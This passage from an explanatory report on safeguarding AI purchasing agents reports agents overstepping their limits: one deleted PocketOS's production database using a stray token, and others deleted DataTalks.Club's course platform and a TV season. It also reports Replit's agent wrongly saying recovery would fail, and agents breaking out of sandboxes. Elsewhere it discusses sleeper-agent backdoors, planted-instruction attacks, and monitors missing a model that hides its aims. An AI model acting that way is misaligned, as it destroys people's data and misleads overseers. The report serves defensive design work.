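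On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She rejected the idea that Anthropic might interfere with its models in mid-operation, because it could not access them after delivery. Opacity did not distinguish Anthropic from other vendors either, since all such models are opaque. That left the Pentagon's lack of trust in Anthropic. The Pentagon's lawyers had by then turned to another fear, that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version, but Lin found no articulable reason to expect sabotage.

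The law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin thought Congress meant covert acts, not an open argument about contract terms. She also noted that the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. She concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, but she left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system. Thayer had filed a brief on the government's side in the parallel case.

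In that case, by contrast, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude as a security risk, in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In effect, the majority accepted Anthropic's influence over how its models work as a risk in itself.

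The outcome depended largely on the verb "manipulate". The 2018 Act mentions sabotage, but it also covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a system. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took the verb to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, with or without a bad motive, so what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had aimed the Act at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that the majority's reading would cover any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, shares her concern and had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

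The two rulings can coexist because they concern different laws. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the appeals court's judges to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

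A precaution can reasonably ignore motive. A bank's two-signature rule does, and a commander who loses a system in mid-operation is no better off if the vendor acted on principle. But a precaution also has to fit the danger, and the people defending this one named different dangers. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that even without the fear of a remote off switch, the Pentagon was still concerned that "the model is unpredictable". The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, suggested that the main issue was trust and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports.

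Replacing Claude with another vendor's model may well solve the Pentagon's problem if the problem is new red lines, but not if it is unpredictability and the new model is equally opaque. In that case, the Pentagon needs access limits and monitoring for every model it uses.

Customers often change vendors without declaring the old one a security risk. Anthropic's lawyer argued that the Pentagon could simply decline to buy a model that did not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The Pentagon said that its ordinary purchasing powers would not adequately address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. This concern is reasonable, but Lin noted that Michael's memorandum had not mentioned it, and she found no discussion of less intrusive measures in the record.

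The dispute also affected Anthropic's other customers. More than 100 businesses contacted the company about the government's actions. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The purchasing firm could lose its vendor just as suddenly, even if nothing is wrong with the model. It can prepare by testing a second model and keeping written instructions for paying invoices by hand. The replacement would have no record with the firm's suppliers, so it should start under tighter limits.

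### Hidden behaviour from training

The fear of a poisoned version involves both kinds of distrust, because a dishonest vendor would be acting through the model. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described the software version of this problem in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into a form that computers can run. Thompson described a compiler that secretly adds a back door whenever it translates the program that checks passwords.

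An inspector could find this trick by reading the compiler's source code, so Thompson added a second one that puts both tricks back in whenever the compiler translates a new version of itself. He could then delete them from the source. The source would contain nothing malicious, but each new compiler would still produce the back door. Thompson's moral was that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

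In 2005 David A. Wheeler proposed a partial answer for software, which is to compile the suspect compiler's source code with a second, independent compiler and use the result to check whether the suspect one matches its source. This works because the same source code, compiled under the same conditions, should give the same program. There is no comparable check for AI models, because nobody wrote their behaviour down as source code, and two vendors who train models separately will get different weights even if both are honest.

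Testing can miss harmful behaviour that appears only under specific conditions. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A purchasing agent could similarly pay every invoice correctly except those with a particular reference number. The firm could test it on three million ordinary invoices without finding the flaw. A private copy of the model would have the same flaw, since the behaviour would be in the weights.

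Thompson's argument applies to every supplier, so it gives no reason to single one out. Lin similarly pointed out that many of the Pentagon's technology vendors could slip unwanted functions into an update if they wanted to. An operator who treats one vendor as worse than the rest needs evidence about that vendor, such as past deception or a government with power over it and a motive to use that power. Even an honest vendor could supply a model with planted behaviour if a rogue employee or an outsider had tampered with its training data.

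An operator can limit the damage from planted behaviour without knowing whether any exists. The behaviour would have to act through the agent's accounts, where the bank's cap and the clerk's phone calls to suppliers still apply. A second vendor's model is also a better check against planted behaviour than against ordinary mistakes, because two independent vendors are unlikely to plant the same trigger.

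### When the vendor vouches for the model

Much of what a firm knows about a new model comes from the company selling it, so doubts about the vendor's candour become doubts about the model. Suppose the vendor charges $5,000 a month for an agent, and the contract limits its liability to a year's fees, or $60,000. If the agent loses the firm $3 million in a day, the vendor bears at most 2% of the loss. It can publish its most flattering test results and stop looking for failures a little early without lying.

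A vendor's statements deserve more weight when making them could hurt the vendor. Amodei risked losing a large customer when he told the Pentagon what Claude could not do reliably. But a reputation for caution can attract other customers, and Michael accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for publicity. Rivals also have an interest in how a vendor is judged. In an internal memo that reportedly reached the press, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's new Pentagon deal "safety theater".

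A claim is also more believable when someone with the knowledge and motive to contradict it has not done so. The evidence that Anthropic could not reach models it had delivered came from one of its own executives. Lin could still give it weight because the government, which was fighting the case and using the models, offered nothing to rebut it.

A purchasing firm rarely has such a well-informed opponent. Outside reviewers can check some of the vendor's claims, and the firm can also ask the vendor to back them with money. Suppose the vendor says that the agent sends fewer than one payment in 100,000 to the wrong account. The firm makes 20,000 payments a month of $3,000 each on average, so if the claim is true and the errors fall at random, it should lose less than $600 a month on average. A vendor that believes its own figure should be willing to cover those losses for a little more than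 that. If it asks for $6,000 a month, it may think the rate is closer to one in 10,000.

The price is an imperfect guide, because one fault could affect all the vendor's customers at once, and a prudent vendor would charge extra or cap its total payout. But if the vendor won't cover even small, isolated losses for ten times their expected cost, the firm should not use the vendor's figure in the break-even formula.

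## Limiting what the system can reach and making its actions reversible

A firm that cannot verify its vendor's error rate can still limit what the agent's accounts are allowed to do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from universities and companies including Google and Nvidia, argues that operators should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce their rules in the software around it. The paper examines eleven real attacks on agents and traces at least six of them partly to access the agent did not need.

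Limits also determine how much damage a successful attack can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body for AI developers, points out that the same planted instruction may do little harm if the agent has narrow permissions, but a great deal if it has stored passwords and access to all the firm's files.

The purchasing firm can set the agent's limits in six steps. It lists every action the agent can take, rates each one, removes access the job does not need, isolates the access that remains, makes actions reversible where possible, and has the agent stop and ask when it is unsure.

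### Listing every action

The firm could draw up the list from the agent's job description or from its accounts. The job description is shorter and everyone understands it, but accounts usually allow more than the job requires, so a list based on the job description could leave out some of what the agent can do.

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine job for PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in the company's staging environment, which is used for testing away from live data, when it ran into a login problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token (in effect a password for programs) that it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had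 created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave authority over the company's whole account with Railway, its hosting provider.

The deletion took nine seconds and removed both the live database and its backups, which were in the same volume. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

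Railway later recovered the data. In the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab disputes Crane's complaint that every token had full authority. He says narrower tokens existed but concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious. Most of the narrower tokens he lists restrict a program to one workspace, project or environment, not to one kind of action, so a token for managing live web addresses might still have been able to delete live data.

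A list of the token's intended uses would have included only managing web addresses and missed that the token could also delete everything the company had. The purchasing firm should therefore list everything that each account and password the agent could use allows it to do, including any left in files it can read. For example, the agent's account in the ordering system may let it change suppliers' bank details, delete old orders and give itself further permissions, none of which its job requires.

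### Rating impact, likelihood and reversibility

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise operators to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Combining the three ratings into one score makes ranking quick, but it is better to keep them separate because actions with the same score can need different safeguards. Suppose an agent misfiles 100 emails a month at a cost of $5 each, and once in a hundred years deletes a purchasing archive worth $600,000. Both cost an average of $500 a month, but the firm can tolerate the misfiled emails, whereas it needs a backup of the archive.

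Whether an action can be reversed depends on who has to cooperate and how quickly. The firm can cancel a draft order by itself. It can recover a duplicate payment if the supplier is honest, but money sent to a thief may be unrecoverable within hours, and nobody can recall a leaked price list. The firm should test its ways of undoing actions before it needs them, and should not rely on the agent to say what can be undone. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted a user's live database and told him that restoring it would not work, but he then recovered the data himself.

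Likelihood is the hardest to rate. A clean record helps estimate how likely ordinary errors are, but the firm should assume that someone will try to exploit any action useful to a thief. It should also rate actions in combination. Changing a supplier's bank details moves no money, and paying an invoice is routine, but doing one after the other is the usual way to steal a payment.

The agencies say that designers or operators, rather than the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval.

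### Removing access the job does not need

A firm applying least privilege can either list what the agent must not do and allow everything else, or list what it may do and refuse everything else, which is called default-deny. A list of prohibitions is quick to write and rarely blocks legitimate work, but someone has to think of every harmful action beforehand, and nobody notices an omission until the agent exploits it. An omission from a list of permissions stops legitimate work, so somebody complains and the firm fixes it. For actions that move money or delete records, a missing permission does much less damage than a missing prohibition.

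In the agencies' procurement scenario, the organisation skips this step to reduce friction and gives its agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract files. An attacker then takes over one of the agent's minor tools. He isn't authorised to alter contracts or approve payments, but he sends the agent carefully worded requests and it does both without setting off an alert.

That makes the agent a confused deputy, like the one that deleted the firewall logs for an employee. An ordinary permission check does not catch the fraud because it confirms only that the agent may approve payments. To catch it, the check would have to establish who wanted this payment and why.

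Removing access would have reduced the damage. An agent that pays invoices may need to read contracts but has no reason to change them. The firm can't take away the agent's ability to pay, however, so it has to tie each payment to records the attacker doesn't control. The payment software could refuse any invoice without a matching order and a delivery recorded by the warehouse, and could send money only to the bank account on file. A cleverly worded request could then do little more than get a real supplier paid early for goods the firm had received. The software has to check these records at every payment. The agencies warn that attackers can exploit a permission that a system checked only at start-up.

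The firm must also choose between permanent and temporary permissions. The Frontier Model Forum considers it promising to grant a permission only when a task requires it and revoke it straight afterwards, but notes that this makes agents less convenient for recurring work. A person could not grant permission for a payment every two minutes, so the matching order can serve as the permission instead, allowing one payment of a set amount and then expiring. A person can grant permission for less frequent actions, such as adding a new supplier, for an hour at a time.

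### Why the right permissions are hard to fix in advance

Least privilege was designed for programs whose tasks are known in advance. The developer of a phone app knows what it does, picks its permissions from a fixed list and shows them to the user. But an agent's user describes the task in ordinary language and may change it halfway through.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who asks an agent to comment on an issue in GitLab, a service for managing software projects, to say that the team is working on it. The agent needs only to open that issue's page and write in the comment box. The programmer then asks for a summary of the same issue, so the agent needs to read the discussion but no longer needs to write. The operator could restart the agent with new permissions, which is safe but erases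 what it has learned. Or the agent could continue with changed permissions, even though its working memory may by then contain text from strangers.

The purchasing firm has the same difficulty with some tasks but not others. Paying an invoice involves one amount, one account and one order, but sorting out a problem with the March delivery might require reading a contract, emailing a haulier or refusing a payment, and nobody knows which until the agent has looked into it.

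A second AI model could read each request and set the permissions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that nobody can guarantee this model will choose correctly, and that outside text may mislead it too. Even a simple rule like "do not share sensitive data" is hard to enforce, because software needs an exact definition of "sensitive" and people usually decide from the context. The paper treats reliably translating ordinary language into enforceable rules as an unsolved research problem.

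Until someone solves it, the firm can give the agent only a few kinds of task, each with its own fixed permissions, and leave everything else to staff. This gives up some of the flexibility that made the agent attractive, but the firm was not using much of it for routine invoices.

### Isolating what remains

Some permissions are dangerous mainly in combination. A Frontier Model Forum brief names three: access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders and the ability to send messages out. An agent with all three can read a stranger's email, follow instructions hidden in it and send the stranger the firm's secrets. The brief describes a proposal that no agent should have all three at once, at least in riskier uses. The purchasing agent, as first installed, has all three and can also spend money.

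The firm could keep one agent or split the job between two. A single agent is cheaper to run and sees everything on the invoice, including the note saying that the second pallet is free. If the firm uses two, one reads the emails but cannot reach the bank or other suppliers' prices, and the other prepares payments but never sees an email. The reading agent fills in a form with the supplier's number, invoice number, amount and date, and ordinary software checks each entry before passing it on. The form must not have a free-text box, because an instruction planted in an email could pass through it to the payment agent. A clerk therefore has to handle the note about the pallet, since the form has no place for it.

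A planted email could still make the reading agent enter a false amount. Comparing the amount with the order should catch that, so the firm needs that check even after splitting the job.

The firm should also test new versions of the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program's actions from affecting anything outside it. The PocketOS agent was also working in a separate environment, but it could reach a password for the live system, so a sandbox should contain no live passwords. The agencies add that agents should not be able to write to the logs that record their actions. Sandboxes can fail. Agents in OpenAI's internal tests broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. The firm should therefore still leave the daily cap with its bank.

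### Making actions reversible

A draft takes effect only if someone releases it, so nothing happens if everyone is busy. A delayed action goes ahead unless someone stops it. Drafts therefore suit large or unusual actions, which are few enough for a person to release one by one. Delays are better for routine payments, because staff could not keep up with 20,000 drafts a month.

In April 2026, Railway already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but only when people requested them through its website. Deletions requested by programs, including the agent's, took effect immediately. Railway now delays both. The purchasing firm similarly has to cover every route by which money can leave, so the bank is a better place for the delay than the ordering system.

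The delay on payments should be counted in working days, since a 48-hour delay that starts on Friday afternoon ends on Sunday. With a delay of one working day, the clerk who compares the bank's statement with delivery records each morning can check pending payments instead and cancel any bad ones, rather than trying to recover the money afterwards. Suppliers would wait a day longer unless the agent started a day earlier, which it usually could.

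Backups protect records only if they survive whatever destroys the original. In February 2026 DataTalks.Club, a site for online courses, lost two and a half years of homework and projects, along with the automatic backups, when a coding agent deleted its course platform. The site's operator, alexeyondata, explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* that he let the agent run commands on his hosting account. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he had put a new website in the same set-up as the course platform, although the agent advised him to keep them separate. While removing some duplicates, the agent used an old file that described the live platform, and it deleted the platform instead of the duplicates.

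Amazon, the hosting company, found a copy that he could not see from his own account and restored it after 24 hours. Separate accounts for the two sites, or the hosting company's protection against deletion, would probably have prevented the loss. He has since turned on that protection. He also keeps backups that the same command cannot delete, and he runs all such commands himself. Every night a program restores one of the backups to check that it works.

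The nightly test is worth copying. A Swedish competition show lost a finished season in 2026 when an agent deleted it and the backup turned out to have failed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. TV4, which had commissioned the show, blamed "the human factor". The editors had to cut the season again from the raw footage.

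The bank's daily cap does not reverse anything, but it still limits the loss if the drafts, delays and checks all fail.

### Stopping when unsure

The agencies recommend default settings that make an agent stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. The firm can let the agent judge when it is uncertain or write down the circumstances in which the agent must stop.

The agent's own judgement can pick up problems that no rule anticipates, such as a covering letter saying the supplier has gone into liquidation. But an agent that is wrong and confident will not stop. PocketOS's agent was under written instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane questioned it afterwards, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and that it should have asked him first.

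Fixed rules don't depend on the agent's confidence. The payment software can stop a payment whenever the invoice differs from the order by more than 2%, the warehouse has no record of the delivery, or the bank details have changed. The firm should use both methods and track how many questions reach its staff. If nobody answers, the payment should wait.

### The purchasing agent before and after

The table compares the agent as first installed, when it had a broad account and no limits, to the same agent after the six steps. The firm has $30 million in the bank and pays out about $2 million on an ordinary day.

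| Action | Access at first | Largest loss | Access afterwards | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay invoices | Any amount, to any account | $30 million | Up to $40,000 each, to accounts on file, with a matching order and delivery; drafts above that; one working day's delay and a cap of $3 million a day at the bank | $3 million for each day's payments that the clerk fails to stop |
| Change suppliers' bank details | Direct changes to the supplier file | $2 million on an ordinary day, if every payment goes astray | Proposals only; a clerk phones the supplier | About $150,000 a month for an average supplier, if the clerk approves a false change |
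| Order goods | Any amount, from anyone | No fixed limit, since orders can exceed the bank balance | Up to $40,000 each and $3 million a day, from known suppliers; drafts above that | $3 million a day in unwanted goods, less what suppliers take back |
| Read and send email | All company mail, to any address | Every price and contract in the mailboxes, permanently | The invoice mailbox only; standard replies to addresses on file | A misleading standard reply to a known supplier |
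| Change or delete records | Orders, invoices, logs and backups | All purchasing records | New entries only; nightly copies in a separate account | One day's entries |
| Change its own permissions | Administrator's rights | $30 million, since it could lift the firm's other limits | None | Nothing by this route |

The losses overlap, so adding them would count some money twice. The $3 million for payments is the loss if the software's comparison with orders and deliveries fails completely. If the comparison works, a thief would have to be a supplier already, or deceive the clerk who checks new bank details.

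Most of the improvement comes from removing access that the agent never needed. It can do its work just as well without the ability to delete records or set its own permissions. The limits on payments and email, however, will sometimes stop it from finishing a legitimate task.

### How much work an agent still finishes

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss on 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. The tasks took about seven steps on average, and the agent had about 33 tools to choose from. Every task required the agent to change its plan along the way and to follow some helpful instruction from outside, such as a checkout page's request that the customer log in first.

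The table compares undefended agents with several designs that limit what an agent can do. It shows the share of tasks each completed when nobody was attacking.

| Design | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 53% | 52% | 60% |
| DRIFT: sets limits from an initial plan, then checks departures from it | 30% | 37% | 33% |
| Progent: adjusts tool permissions during the task | 7% | 25% | 13% |
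| Tool Filter: chooses the permitted tools at the start | 8% | 2% | 2% |
| CaMeL: fixes the whole plan at the start | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In CaMeL, one model sees only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. Another model reads the outside material but cannot use any tools. Text in the outside material therefore can't add a step to the plan, whether it is a planted instruction or a helpful request to log in. Tool Filter often removed tools that looked irrelevant at first but turned out to be essential. Progent made mistakes when assigning permissions across many tools, and these accumulated until it had blocked almost everything useful.

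Planted instructions succeeded against the three undefended models in 12% to 38% of attempts. DRIFT reduced that to 1% to 3%. CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent completed no tasks.

These results probably overstate the loss for a firm with staff on hand. Agents in the experiment often stopped to ask for confirmation, so the researchers told them to finish without asking. In a firm, a purchasing agent that lacks permission for an action can ask a clerk. The three models tested are also fairly old, although Li and colleagues report that the defences did badly with GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 too.

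A more recent experiment found that CaMeL caused a much smaller drop in task completion. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 112 multi-step professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to four specialists. The share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers first had to describe exactly what each tool would return, because the planning model writes its program before it receives any results. A version that also controls what the agents may send one another reduced completion by less than one further point for the two strongest models.

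Better models explain part of the difference between the two experiments, but the tasks probably explain more of it. Li and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that nobody could plan from the start. In AgentDojo, an older set of tests on which CaMeL had done well, they found that only 6 of the 97 tasks required a change of plan.

An invoice with a matching order is predictable, since the firm can write down the steps before the email arrives, but a disputed delivery is not. The firm could therefore use a strict design for routine payments and give disputes to staff, perhaps helped by an agent that can read the files but not pay. The firm can test the strict design by replaying a month of old invoices with payments switched off and counting how many the agent fails to finish. If the share completed fell by 13.4 percentage points, as it did for the strongest models, about 2,700 more invoices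 a month would go back to the clerks.

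## Arranging approvals and alarms that people will still attend to

The limits on the purchasing agent give the firm's staff new work. Clerks phone suppliers about changed bank details, release large payments and settle the disputes that the agent can't. The firm may also install a monitor, software that watches the agent's actions and raises an alarm when one looks harmful. Somebody then has to investigate the alarms, nearly all of which will be false because harm is rare.

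Suppose each of the month's 20,000 tasks takes 50 actions, such as opening an email, looking up an order or preparing a payment, so the agent takes a million actions a month. Suppose also that two of them are harmful, and that the monitor catches 90% of harmful actions but also flags one harmless action in 1,000. In an average month, the monitor will raise 1.8 genuine alarms and about 1,000 false ones. A clerk who opens an alarm has about one chance in 560 of finding a real problem.

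If each review takes $5 of the clerk's time, the firm spends about $5,000 a month to catch 1.8 harmful actions, or about $2,800 for each. By the break-even rule, the reviews pay only if each harm they catch would have cost more than that. More generally, let p be the share of actions that are harmful, d the share of those that the monitor catches, f the false alarm rate and r the cost of a review. Each harm caught then costs

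r × (1 + (1 − p)f/(pd))

When harm is rare, the cost is close to rf/(pd), so halving the false alarm rate, f, roughly halves the cost. Raising the detection rate, d, from 90% to 100% lowers it by only a tenth.

| What the monitor watches | False alarm rate | False alarms a month | Cost of reviews per harm caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All million actions | 0.4% | 4,000 | $11,000 |
| All million actions | 0.1% | 1,000 | $2,800 |
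| All million actions | 0.01% | 100 | $280 |
| The 20,000 payments only | 0.1% | 20 | $60 |

The top row uses a real rate, reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. An automated reviewer for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stopped 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's own staff.

The bottom row is the cheapest, and the firm can achieve that result without a better monitor. A planted email costs the firm no money until the agent prepares a payment, so the monitor can check only that step and ignore the other 49 actions in each task. It would then miss a leaked price list, but an agent that can send only standard replies to addresses on file has little opportunity to leak one.

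All these figures assume that the clerk recognises a genuine problem when she sees one. After several hundred false alarms, she may not.

### How carefully people check

Most of the evidence on whether people keep attending to approval requests comes from coding agents, because they ask for permission often. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of its permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

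A high acceptance rate doesn't prove people are careless. If one payment in 10,000 is harmful, a perfect clerk will approve 99.99% of payments. To find out whether people are reading the requests, someone has to slip in one they should refuse.

In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers worked on code in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

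The testers had no code of their own to lose, and the prompts interrupted their other work, so a clerk whose job is to check payments would probably do better. If the clerk did no better, each harm caught would cost the firm about $20,000 instead of $2,800. A clerk who handled all 1,000 false alarms would see about 46 each working day, and the testers refused almost nothing after about that many.

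People also miss threats when they are looking for them. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or refuse an agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player missed a third of them. About 35% of players caught every threat, but many of them did so partly by refusing a lot of safe commands. Only 21% caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Wauters points out that threats are much rarer in daily work. Anthropic's testers may have done worse than the players because they had only one threat to find, but the two groups differed in too many other ways to be sure.

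The Decoder reports, from an Anthropic study of February 2026, that new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, according to Anthropic's text as reposted by The Greek Courier (2026). They seem to watch the work and intervene when it goes wrong instead of approving each step. That can be sensible for a programmer supervising an agent on her own screen, but it is less useful to the purchasing firm, whose agent pays an invoice every two minutes through the night.

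Other users get rid of the prompts altogether. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some users of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, responded to frequent approval requests by switching to a mode in which the software enforces no limits. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI gave standing permission for every command that begins with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. Anthropic found that nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had also written standing permissions for commands, and many of these were just as broad. Requiring too many approvals can therefore leave an operator with less protection than requiring a few.

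Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of automation can also wear away the skills that checking requires. They complain that developers leave most of the checking to users but give them few means of doing it well. The firm can have each clerk process some invoices from scratch every month, so that she remembers what a wrong one looks like. It can also show her the invoice, the order and the bank account on file beside each request, so that she doesn't have to search three systems to check a payment.

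The forged invoices that the firm uses to test its clerks would also increase the share of alarms that deserve a refusal. If the firm adds 20 forgeries a month to the 1,000 false alarms, about one alarm in 47 will deserve a refusal, instead of one in 560. Reviewing those 20 costs $100. One in 47 may still be too few to keep a clerk alert.

### Choosing what needs approval beforehand

Under the rule from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, the designer or operator, never the agent, decides when the agent must ask for approval. An agent that decided for itself would fail to ask when it wrongly judged that it didn't need to, as PocketOS's coding agent did. A thief could also trick it into not asking by emailing it that the manager had already approved a payment. The agent may ask for help more often than the rules require, as long as it can't ask less often.

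The agencies want approval before any high-impact action, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. They would also require a person to approve every request to delete logs. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends confirmation before high-stakes or irreversible actions, but warns that prompts people passively click through may create only an illusion of oversight. The list of actions that need approval should therefore be short.

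A useful test of whether an action needs approval beforehand is whether a check the next day could still put things right. It could for a misfiled invoice, but probably not for a large payment to a thief. Suppose a clerk has to release every payment above $40,000, and the only ones in a month are 40 payments of $200,000. The clerk gets about two requests per working day, few enough to read properly.

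People can review most other actions later. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this. A model read each session after it had ended, including the agent's written reasoning, and sent suspicious cases to people. According to AINews, OpenAI reported about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest severity among tens of millions of sessions up to March 2026. Later review doesn't delay the work, and the reviewer can see how the whole session turned out, but it can't prevent harm that the agent does before the review.

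The purchasing firm could also have a clerk examine a random 5% of payments each month, which would cost $2,000 at $2 each. Sampling is good at finding common faults. If the agent pays 40 invoices twice in a month, the sample has an 87% chance of including at least one of the duplicates, but it has only a 5% chance of including a single theft. The firm can therefore use sampling to find faults that no approval rule covers, but it still needs approvals for large payments.

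People may also pay more attention to larger decisions. Anthropic found that users rejected 3% of requests for single actions but 39% of the plans that Claude proposed before starting work. Some of those rejections must reflect taste in programming more than danger, but people clearly read the plans. The firm could have the agent submit one daily list of unusual payments, with reasons, instead of a separate request for each.

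### Automated reviewers

Vendors of coding agents now give many approval decisions to a second AI model. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's Codex. Of these, 9,280 took place inside a sandbox and needed no review. Each of the other 720 would previously have interrupted a person. The reviewing model approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, so it stopped to ask a person only three times.

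The reviewer also makes mistakes. It stopped 0.9% of real requests that users had approved. In tests with invented cases, it let through 9.7% of the actions in which an agent overstepped its instructions and 0.7% of those involving text planted to make the agent run an attacker's code or send data out.

Anthropic tested its reviewer on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had overstepped, and the reviewer missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 8% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to. A reviewer for the purchasing agent could make the same mistake if it took "clear the backlog by Friday" as permission to pay disputed invoices.

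A reviewer that blocks very little may be accurate or merely lenient. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the reviewer in the coding tool Cursor blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and that about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. Some business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. These figures measure convenience but don't include the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer allows. Gomes and McPeak offer an easy test of a reviewer's instructions, which is to run the same case repeatedly. If the reviewer allows it six times and blocks it four times, the instructions are probably unclear.

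Automated reviewers do better than people, at least when the people are tired. In the study with 1,053 testers, Anthropic's reviewer blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89%. It missed only six that a tester had refused, so requiring the tester's approval as well would have raised the total only to 943.

Anthropic sells the product and had an interest in this result. Its evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. But users chose the mode themselves, and cautious users may have chosen differently from careless ones.

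Trajectory Labs, an outside company, also made 720 prompt injection attempts for Anthropic, and none succeeded against three Claude models with the reviewer switched on. But only 0.09% succeeded on average without the reviewer, so nearly all the protection came from the models themselves.

Neither vendor treats its reviewer as a replacement for careful human checks. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues warn that OpenAI's reviewer can't be relied on to stop a model that is hiding its aims, because the model could submit a request that looks harmless.

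An operator can use an automated reviewer and still follow the agencies' rule if the operator has already decided which actions go to the reviewer and which go to a person. The agencies suggest having several agents approve moderate-risk actions, and having a person also approve high-risk ones. Of the 20,000 payments, a reviewer with Anthropic's 0.4% false-positive rate would stop about 80 harmless ones a month. A clerk could check four of those a day without becoming inattentive.

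If the reviewer stops many more than that, the agent's permissions may be the problem. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a guide for Codex users, advises redrawing the boundary when too many routine actions need review, rather than teaching the reviewer to keep approving them. For instance, if half the alarms concern a freight company that adds a fuel charge to every order, the firm should write a rule for fuel charges.

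### Who sets the threshold

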